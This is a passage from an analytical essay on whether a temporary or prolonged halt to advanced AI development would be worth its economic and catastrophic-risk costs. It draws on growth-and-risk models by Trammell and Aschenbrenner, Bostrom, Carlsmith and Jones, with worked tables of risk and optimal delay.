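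Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, puts more blame on inequality. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which draws on more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, he argues that elites take a growing share of wealth and fight each other for power. Their society then becomes too corrupt and divided to withstand a war, a drought or an epidemic. He thinks ordinary people often lived better after an empire fell, but he expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because people now depend on global trade and governments have nuclear weapons.

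If Kemp is right, a halt would be dangerous mainly where the rich kept getting richer while wages didn't rise. But advanced AI could also concentrate wealth and power, and Kemp counts big technology companies among the groups that create today's most serious dangers. So his theory gives critics of a halt little support.

People can also lose skills by not using them. The economist Lanier Benkard estimated that when Lockheed was building its TriStar airliner, it lost almost 40% of its accumulated production experience each year. In the 2000s, American engineers had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, after a gap of more than a decade. The original staff had kept few records, and most of them had left. Solving the problem took several years and about $69 million.

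They did succeed, though, and very few people had ever known how to make Fogbank. A skill that thousands of companies use every day would be much harder to lose. In a country whose workforce halved, some specialised trades might well disappear, but the country could import what it no longer made as long as other countries still made it.

### Earlier societies that stopped growing

Before 1800, output per person in most countries grew by less than 0.2% a year over the long run, yet many states lasted for centuries. Japan had about 250 years of internal peace under the Tokugawa shoguns, although its population hardly grew after the 1720s.

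Most of those states had little public debt by modern standards, but the Dutch Republic was an exception. It was the richest country in Europe when its growth more or less stopped in about 1670, and by 1713 interest took up most of the tax revenue of Holland, its largest province. The Dutch let their navy run down and lost their place as a great power, but they remained rich, and the republic lasted until French troops invaded in 1795.

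The Soviet Union is the most worrying modern case. Its growth slowed from the 1970s and had almost stopped by the late 1980s, and the country broke up in 1991. Russian output then fell by about 40%, and men's life expectancy dropped by around six years. This decline began within 20 years of the slowdown. But Soviet citizens could not vote their government out, and Friedman thinks a key trigger was that they could see themselves falling further behind the West. In a worldwide halt, no country would be pulling ahead with advanced AI.

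Greece is a closer guide to what might happen in a rich democracy. Its output per person fell by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013, a much faster fall than a halt would be likely to cause. Hospitals ran short of supplies, hundreds of thousands of people emigrated, and the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn won about 7% of the vote. But elections remained free, and the courts later convicted Golden Dawn's leaders of running a criminal organisation. Greece also received large loans from other European countries, and similar loans might not be available if several big economies needed rescuing at once.

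A 20-year halt is unlikely to cause decline across the rich world. Japan has remained stable through a longer period of slow growth, and the first people to spend their whole childhood under the halt would reach voting age only shortly before it ended.

After 50 years, those people would make up nearly half of all adults, and governments would have had much longer to build up debt. Some countries would probably be in decline, most likely those with high debts, very low birth rates and weak institutions. Italy's living standards slipped a little between 2008 and 2019, even without a halt. Decline could spread across most of the world only if many governments failed at about the same time, perhaps in a debt crisis that suddenly cut wages and pensions. Modern weapons would make any such failure more dangerous than it was for the Dutch.

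## Whether a stagnant world faces more risk of catastrophe

Catastrophe could also happen during a halt even if governments were working normally. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and biologists can build some viruses from DNA ordered by mail. Some critics of a halt argue that humanity would be safer hurrying through this dangerous period than stopping in the middle of it. They are mainly concerned with existential catastrophe, an event that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

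### State risk and transition risk

State risk is danger that accumulates with each year spent at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk because a crisis or false alarm could start a war in any year that the weapons exist. Transition risk is danger that comes from moving to a new level of technology, however long people stay there. For example, before the first atomic test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and the test confirmed this.

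Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risk, which grows the longer the world stays in a given condition, from transition risk, which comes from moving to a new one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this distinction to the pace of AI. A pause removes the transition risk of training stronger models for as long as it lasts, but state risk continues. Gan counts models already in use as one source of state risk, so a halt that left them running would not remove the risk they pose.

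If the yearly risk stays constant, it adds up as follows:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^years

| Yearly risk | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 6% | 9% | 14% | 95% |

### MacAskill on stalling at a dangerous level

William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stalling at today's level of technology would be unsustainable. He compares humanity to someone climbing a cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if they stay still and will be safe only at the top. A world that had stayed with 1920s technology, for example, would have gone on burning fossil fuels until they ran out, with little to replace them.

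MacAskill fears that growth will stall because ideas get harder to find and populations shrink. If all the world's new technology came from Switzerland, he writes, progress would be glacial, and a world with a shrinking population could end up with progress that slow. The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, replies that MacAskill overlooks how much the world could gain by educating most people as well as Switzerland does. Schliesser also sees no reason why the next leap in productivity should have the same causes as the last one.

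In a passage quoted in Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022), MacAskill adds that people in a stagnant world would have less economic reason to value critical thinking and might come to prefer "hierarchy and conformity". That would make growth harder to restart.

His argument is much stronger against a permanent halt than against one of 20 years, since a climber can rest for a while. The example of the 1920s also partly supports a halt, because people then had no nuclear weapons and could not engineer viruses. A world stuck at that level of technology would have faced poverty and fuel shortages, but probably less danger of extinction than the world faces now.

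### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a similar argument mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth*. (Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm.) They object that economists studying growth and catastrophe have usually treated stagnation as perfectly safe. If any dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is dangerous too, and growth can reduce the total danger in two ways.

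One is that faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. In simple form,

total danger = the sum, over all levels, of (yearly danger at that level × years spent there)

chance of survival = e^(−total danger)

Suppose humanity has to pass through three levels of technology before it is safe, and spends 50 years at each. The yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% at the first level, 0.3% at the second and 0.1% at the third. Over the 150 years, these risks add up to 0.25, which means a 22% chance of catastrophe. If technology advances twice as fast, the chance drops to 12%. If humanity stops for an additional 50 years at the first level, the chance rises to 26%, and if it stops at the second instead, to 33%. If it stops at any of the three forever, catastrophe is eventually certain.

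All this assumes that a growing world can become safe. If the yearly risk never fell towards zero, catastrophe would eventually be certain, and faster growth would not improve the odds of lasting survival.

### Richer societies paying more for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting danger to fall eventually is that richer people will pay more for safety. An earlier version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), illustrates this with a formula that amounts to

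yearly danger = k × A × x²

where k is a constant, A is how much people could consume with the technology they have, and x is the share of it that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning profitable but risky products or by paying for systems that detect pandemics early.

If A doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, x is cut in half. The yearly danger is then 2 × ¼, or half, of what it was. Rich people are willing to give up the additional consumption because it matters less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. So the danger rises while people are too poor to give up much for safety, then falls as they get richer. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows a similar one.

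In the paper's example, technology improves by 2% a year from 1949 onwards. The yearly risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% today, peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2050 and then declines. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, and a sudden jump ten years ahead in technology would raise it by 0.7 percentage points.

By the same arithmetic, if technology stopped completely today and started again after 20 years, the chance of survival would fall by about 1.3 percentage points. After 50 years it would fall by about 3 points, from 65% to 62%. But more than nine-tenths of the danger in this example comes after the peak, because in the long run the yearly danger shrinks by only 0.4% a year and takes about 170 years to halve.

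Aschenbrenner had made stronger claims when he worked on the model alone. He wrote in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky", and he warned in the abstract of Aschenbrenner (2020) that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. The two papers do not necessarily conflict, because a loss of 3 percentage points, though small compared with the other dangers in the example, is enormous to someone who counts everyone who might live over the next million years.

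In a draft of that earlier paper, Aschenbrenner (2019) assumed that danger rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety. If safety spending has the stronger effect, danger disappears even if people never spend a larger share of their income on safety. If consumption has a moderately stronger effect, danger can rise and then fall. If consumption has a much stronger effect and research also gets harder quickly, people may be unable to avoid an eventual catastrophe.

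That draft assumes that the population grows forever, which drives long-run growth in its model. The later versions do not explain where growth comes from when populations shrink. The 2024 paper assumes that technology keeps improving by a constant percentage.

Without such steady growth, the paper's numbers give humanity a chance of lasting survival only if the level of technology multiplies by more than 32 each time the number of years elapsed doubles. In the earlier worked example, a constant number of researchers eventually raises technology by only about a quarter with each doubling. On these assumptions, a permanent halt with no more researchers than today would end in catastrophe, although it might take many centuries.

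### When slower progress is safer

The main result of the 2025 paper is that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". It need not be as high as possible, because of transition risk. Suppose that

yearly transition risk = c × speed^z

where c is a constant and speed is how fast people introduce new technology. If z is 1, each invention is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, equally dangerous whether people take their turns quickly or slowly. If z is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous. It halves the number of years, so the total transition risk doubles.

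The next table shows a stretch of technological progress that takes 50 years at normal speed. State risk is 0.1% a year, and transition risk adds 0.2 to the total danger at normal speed.

| Speed | Years needed | Chance of catastrophe if z = 1 | Chance of catastrophe if z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 200 | 33% | 22% |
| Half of normal | 100 | 26% | 18% |
| Normal | 50 | 22% | 22% |
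| Twice normal | 25 | 20% | 35% |

AI could fit either pattern. A system that escapes human control may be equally dangerous whenever somebody builds it. But developers in a hurry have less time to learn from one model's failures before they train the next, which suggests that z is above 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge much of this in passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, a business blog post. Permanent stagnation can lower transition risk because people never try the most advanced technologies. If transition risk rises more than in proportion to the speed of experimentation, faster growth makes it worse. But the safest growth rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk. The post concludes that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions", but the passages it quotes do not show that the conditions are narrow.

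Their result also concerns survival over all future time. At 0.1% a year, standing still for a century carries a risk of about 10%, which is less than any figure in the table. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today could therefore prefer to stand still and leave the remaining danger to their descendants.

The Faster, please! newsletter's *AI acceleration* applies the model directly to AI. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to danger. That is true of state risk, but the argument gives no reason to expect the steps to be as safe when people take them four times as fast.

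The 2024 paper includes a case in which safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast other technology advances. In that case, humanity has a chance of surviving forever if growth is slow enough, but faster growth makes catastrophe certain because dangers increase faster than safety measures improve. Supporters of a halt fear the same with AI, because alignment research may need more time than faster development would allow.

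### How a halt differs from general stagnation

In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner listed what someone would have to believe to conclude from their model that faster AI development is safer:

- AI will soon speed up technology across the board, so that slowing AI slows everything.
- Danger depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises little more than in proportion to the speed of development.
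- Policymakers will strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

They added that their result has no bearing on whether to slow particular sectors of AI development. A halt is closer to slowing a particular sector than to general stagnation, since most other technology would keep improving.

Governments could also decide which technologies to advance first. Even without advanced AI, cities can test sewage for new viruses, hospitals can kill airborne germs with ultraviolet light, and companies that sell DNA can check customers' orders. The 2024 paper itself says that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the danger from pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also suggests that favouring protective technology for a few years could be quite valuable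 if transformative AI is close.

But defences would advance more slowly than they might have without a halt. The draft treaty's limits would apply to some of the largest biology models, which could help design vaccines. And if advanced AI would otherwise have done most of the world's research, halting it would slow defences along with everything else. Barnett's view that stopping AI would amount to stopping technology matters most here. If he is right, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model describes a halt fairly well.

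Slower progress would also delay new dangers. In 2016 Canadian scientists assembled horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by mail. It took them about half a year and $100,000. As such work gets easier, more people will be able to do it. A halt would not prevent that, but it would delay more capable AI systems that might guide a beginner through every step, though existing models could already give some help.

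Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula allows a rough comparison of steady and slower growth. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1% and rises in proportion to technology, and the share of income spent on safety doesn't rise. Over 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 6.8% if technology grows steadily at 1.3% a year and 6.0% if the number of researchers stays constant, so slower growth is slightly safer over that period. But in the paper's example, people start paying for safety only when technology is about 65% better than today. Technology reaches that level in 38 years with steady growth and in about 93 years with a constant number of researchers.

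### What advanced AI would do to the danger

Advanced AI that did what its makers intended could reduce other risks. It might design a vaccine within days of an outbreak, find weaknesses in computer networks before attackers did, or help governments check whether rivals were keeping to arms agreements.

It could also increase those risks. Aschenbrenner himself warned in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence could give many people cheap access to new means of mass destruction. According to *Faster, please!*, he considered this a greater threat than AI systems escaping control and thought an international race to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. A country that expected to lose such a race might attack before its rival finished.

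Losing control of AI is another danger. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better than going on if the danger is low now and the peak ahead is very high. Gan's model uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if developers rush in 18 months from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts. That figure is a judgement, but a state risk of 0.1% a year would take nearly 1,400 years to add up to the same chance.

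How much a temporary halt would reduce this danger depends on how fast safety research progresses. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* sensibly argues that, although freezing technology would not freeze society, the dangers of stopping are not necessarily greater than those of continuing.

### Whether governments would buy enough safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption about policymakers is probably the weakest part of their case. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2024 that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even counting only the benefits to people alive today. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion about AI safety in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

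Lack of money does not seem to be the main reason governments underfund protection against catastrophes. In 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on defences against pandemics, or less than 0.05% of American GDP a year. Congress declined to fund most of the plan, even though more than half a million Americans had already died of Covid-19. The United States could have afforded the plan even if it had been somewhat poorer, and Congress might still have rejected it if the country had been somewhat richer.

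Rivalry is another reason to doubt that wealth brings safety. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's early paper, points out that governments build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, no matter how much their citizens consume. The United States and the Soviet Union both grew much richer between 1950 and the mid-1980s, while the world's stock of nuclear warheads rose from about 300 to more than 60,000. The stock then fell by about four-fifths, mainly because the Cold War ended.

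If wealth has little effect on safety, the slower growth from a halt does less harm. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner would then have less reason to expect the danger to ever fall, and a permanent halt at today's level would be no safer.

### Estimates of the background risk

How much this matters depends on background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI. Estimates differ enormously, even for extinction alone.

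| Estimate of extinction risk | Per year | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | about 0.0001% at most | 0.006% |
| Nuclear war and engineered pathogens, according to superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear war and engineered pathogens, according to experts | 0.02% | 1% |
| Everything except AI, according to Toby Ord | 0.09% | 4% |
| All causes, according to Nicholas Stern | 0.1% | 5% |

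Only the figure for natural causes is based on a long record. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived it in 2019 from how long humans and their close relatives have survived.

The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, took part in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, along with experts on each danger. The yearly figures are their median forecasts for 2100 spread evenly over the period. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but hardly moved closer together. The experts' estimate for engineered pathogens was about a hundred times the superforecasters'.

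Ord, a philosopher, described his numbers in *The Precipice* (2020) as rough personal estimates. Most of his total comes from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers. Stern needed a figure for the chance that future generations would not exist, so he assumed 0.1% a year in his 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the numbers in their example to match Stern's, so their model does not confirm his figure.

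We can infer little from experience about dangers this new. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of getting through the past 80 years without one. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The tournament's superforecasters gave forecasts for nuclear war and engineered pathogens killing at least a tenth of humanity that add up to about 0.06% a year, and the experts' forecasts add up to about 0.15%. A yearly risk of 0.1% is therefore a reasonable guess for a disaster on that scale, but it is at the high end for extinction.

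A halt would be responsible only for the part of this risk that advanced AI would have removed, since nuclear weapons exist with or without a halt. If advanced AI would have halved the risk from the first day, a 50-year halt would add about 2.5 percentage points to the chance of extinction using Stern's figure, 0.5 points using the experts' and 0.03 points using the superforecasters'. If advanced AI would instead have made wars and engineered plagues more likely, the halt would lower the risk from those causes while it lasted.

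## Weighing the costs of waiting against the danger it reduces

People who die during a halt lose whatever advanced AI might have done for them, but launching it too early could kill everyone. How long it makes sense to wait depends on how fast safety research reduces that danger, and on whether future generations count or only people alive now.

### People alive today

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only people who are already alive, and asks which launch date would give them the most years of life. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured aging, and everyone's yearly chance of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. An immediate launch would then give them an average of

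(1 − chance of doom) × 1,400 years

compared with 40 years if nobody ever launched. Launching is better as long as the chance of doom is below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous. Each additional year reduces the risk, but some people die before they can benefit. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

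(m₀ + r − (q₀ ÷ q₁) × (m₁ + r)) ÷ (m₀ + r + k)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate while people wait (1 in 40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and k is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The discount rate r measures how much less people value a year of life the further away it is, and q₀ ÷ q₁ compares the quality of life before and after the launch.

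The next table gives some of Bostrom's results. The yearly fall in risk is a percentage of the remaining risk, so a 1% fall lowers a 50% risk to 49.5%.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting | Best wait, 3% discounting and life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none |
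| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years | none |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 11 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years |
| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 16 years | 11 years |
| 99% | 1% | 36 years | 97 years | 48 years |

Waiting for decades is best only when the risk of a failed launch is high and falls slowly. If the risk falls fast, a few years are enough. If it starts low and falls slowly, waiting gains too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. Discounting favours longer waits because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life but barely changes how bad it is to die next year in a failed launch. The prospect of a better life after the launch favours shorter waits.

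In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then test the system itself. Under that assumption, the best pause at that point lasts at most about six years, even if the risk starts at 99%. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The draft treaty would stop development well before any system reached that stage.

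### Why living people might want to wait longer

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Bostrom's figure would be right if people died at the same rate at every age, but most people alive today are young and have decades to live.

The best wait depends heavily on which death rate is used. With no discounting and a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, using a death rate of 0.75% lengthens the best wait from 9 years to 20. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the same change lengthens it from zero to about 26 years. The formula depends on how many people die in the coming year, so Carlsmith's figure is better for the first decade or two of a halt. After that, the death rate would rise as the people now alive grew old.

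The best length of wait also depends on age. Under Bostrom's formula, with the same 50% risk falling by 10% a year, it is about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and about 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. Better medicine would favour a later one, because most people could survive a 50-year halt if narrow AI or ordinary research greatly slowed aging.

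Bostrom leaves out everyone not yet born. In the online discussion of his paper, he wrote that he would not argue that this view is correct or that it is the one he would endorse overall. One participant objected that this view should not guide society's decisions. The reply was that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view and care little about living people in other countries. Bostrom also treats the launch date as if someone could choose it, and he says his results do not support any particular policy on their own.

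### Civilization as a whole

Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people. In an essay published in March 2026, he applies similar reasoning to civilization, which an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could destroy during the delay. He assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, and supposes that safe superintelligence would remove both this risk and ordinary deaths. The reduction in AI risk needed to justify another year of delay then ranges from 0.1 percentage points, for someone who cares only about civilization's survival, to 1 percentage point, for someone who cares mainly about people now alive.

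Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20%, and the halt ends once another year of waiting would add more risk than it removes.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Wait if only living people count (0.75% a year) | Wait if only civilization's survival counts (0.1% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 69 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 28 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 7 years |

Both groups want a short halt if safety research is fast, but they disagree completely if it is slow. If background risk is 0.001% a year, as the superforecasters estimated, people who cared only about civilization would wait about 72 years even if the AI risk fell by 10% a year.

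Carlsmith thinks the necessary reduction would be quite easy to achieve, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years." A 20% risk can fall by one percentage point a year for at most 20 years, and researchers will probably solve the easier problems first. He therefore warns against demanding a formal proof of safety or a near-total consensus before lifting restrictions. If the remaining risk were 1% and hardly falling, further delay could be more dangerous than a launch. This is a serious criticism of the draft treaty, which would require an established consensus and gives little guidance on how to weigh the risk of waiting longer.

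Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so choosing between the rows of these tables is largely a matter of judgement. A halt could also change how much protection each month provides. Researchers would have time to study existing models thoroughly, but they would lack the stronger models they eventually need to make safe, and the AI systems that Carlsmith hopes will do much of the research.

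### Future generations

Longtermists can justify much longer delays. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that advanced technology could one day support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe. Extinction would lose all of those lives and a year's delay only some of them, so he concluded that people who want to maximise total happiness should prioritise the safety of technological development over its speed. By his calculation, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

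On this view, slow growth during the halt would hardly matter, except where it made extinction or permanent decline more likely, because the possible future is so long. If the future lasted a billion years, a 50-year halt would take up one part in 20 million of it.

At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would be unlikely to survive 10,000 years, so Bostrom's figure does not mean that it could safely wait for millions. A longtermist therefore makes much the same comparison as Carlsmith, between the risk that another year of waiting removes and the risk that it adds.

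Critics reply that people cannot predict the distant effects of their actions well enough to base decisions on them. A halt might prevent extinction, but it might also entrench an oppressive world government, or delay a treaty that would have prevented a war. Philosophers such as Hilary Greaves call this problem "cluelessness". If nobody can tell which effects are more likely, it seems reasonable to focus on people alive now and the next few generations.

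Extinction is partly an exception, because it is easy to predict that nobody will be alive afterwards. But it is much harder to tell whether a halt would make extinction more or less likely. David Thorstad also objects that if the yearly risk of extinction stays at 0.1%, humanity can expect to last only about another 1,000 years, so surviving the arrival of AI is worth far less than longtermists suppose. Their argument works only if the yearly risk eventually becomes very small.

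### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

Economists have asked the simpler question of whether to use advanced AI at all. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI would raise annual consumption growth from 2% to 10% but carry a one-time risk, at the start, of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at $250,000, about six times that person's annual consumption.

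Whether the reduced danger justifies the costs of waiting depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones measures this with a number called gamma, which is higher when the value falls faster. When gamma is 1, a case called log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. Higher values reflect more cautious assumptions, under which well-being has a ceiling. If a year of life today is worth 6 units, for example, infinite wealth might raise it only to 7.

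Longer lives do not lose value in the same way. If AI also halved the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, Jones would accept a much larger risk. The stagnation columns use his equation but assume that growth without AI is zero instead of 2%.

| Gamma | Highest acceptable risk, 2% growth without AI | Same, stagnation without AI | AI halves the death rate, 2% growth without it | Same, stagnation without AI |
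|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 44% | 57% | 63% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 12% | 29% | 34% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 7% | 27% | 30% |

If AI offered only faster growth, the prospect of permanent stagnation would more than double the risk that cautious people should accept. But if AI also offered longer lives, stagnation would have much less effect on how much risk they should accept. Longer lives are therefore a stronger reason to take the risk than higher incomes are.

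Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In a version of the model where AI makes people infinitely rich and gamma is 2, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI does not lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI does. The 91% figure partly reflects Jones's assumptions that lower death rates make the population grow faster forever and that more people means more total well-being.

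Jones does not model a temporary halt, though he says it may be best to delay AI until safety research has reduced the risk. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024). After correcting an error in his code, he found that a pause was best in certain cases.

Growiec and Prettner are far more cautious. In their baseline, with a gamma of 1.5, people should accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28% to raise annual growth from 1.75% to 30%. With log utility, the limit rises to 45%. They mention in a footnote that growth without advanced AI might fall below 1.75%. If it fell to zero, the baseline limit would rise only to 0.38%.

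Their low limit depends heavily on how they measure well-being. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be just better than death. In the baseline, people therefore already have 99.5% of the highest possible well-being, and no amount of growth could improve their lives much. If people consumed only 500 times that minimum, the same equations would give a limit of about 2.7%. The baseline also leaves out longer lives, which made the largest difference in Jones's cautious cases.

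### What stagnation does to the best length of a halt

Bostrom's tables hold the quality of life constant until AI is launched, so they describe a stagnant world. Ordinary growth would improve life during the wait and make a longer halt worthwhile, while decline would make a shorter one better.

In one case from his table, the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, people discount the future by 3%, and life after the launch is twice as good as today's. If people value income as in Jones's log version, losing a quarter of their income makes a year of life about 5% less valuable. Under these assumptions, Bostrom's formula gives the following results.

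| What happens during the halt | Best wait with Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | Best wait with Carlsmith's death rate (0.75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes grow by 1.5% a year | 30 years | 66 years |
| Incomes stay flat | 27 years | 54 years |
| Incomes stay flat, and catastrophes add 0.1 points to the death rate | 26 years | 52 years |
| Incomes fall by 1% a year | 25 years | 48 years |
| Incomes stay flat, and catastrophes add 1 point to the death rate | 19 years | 36 years |

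Complete stagnation shortens the best wait from 30 years to 27, or from 66 to 54. Stagnation matters more in a longer halt because the lost income has more time to build up. The speed of safety research matters more than stagnation does in either case. If the risk fell by 10% a year instead of 1%, the best wait with flat incomes and Bostrom's death rate would be 11 years instead of 27.

For people who care mainly about civilization's survival, stagnation matters because it could raise the background risk. In the earlier example with a 20% risk from AI, suppose political conflict in a stagnant world doubled the background risk to 0.2% a year. If the AI risk fell by 10% a year, the best wait would drop from 28 years to 22. If it fell by only 1% a year, the best wait would drop from 69 years to zero.

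Stagnation could also slow safety research, for instance if governments short of money cut its funding. Suppose research reduces a 20% risk by a tenth each year, so that 7% remains after ten years. If the reduction then slowed to 1% a year, another year of waiting would remove only 0.07 percentage points of risk, less than the annual background risk of 0.1%. Even someone who cared only about civilization's survival should then end the halt after 10 years, instead of the 28 that would be justified if progress stayed at 10%.
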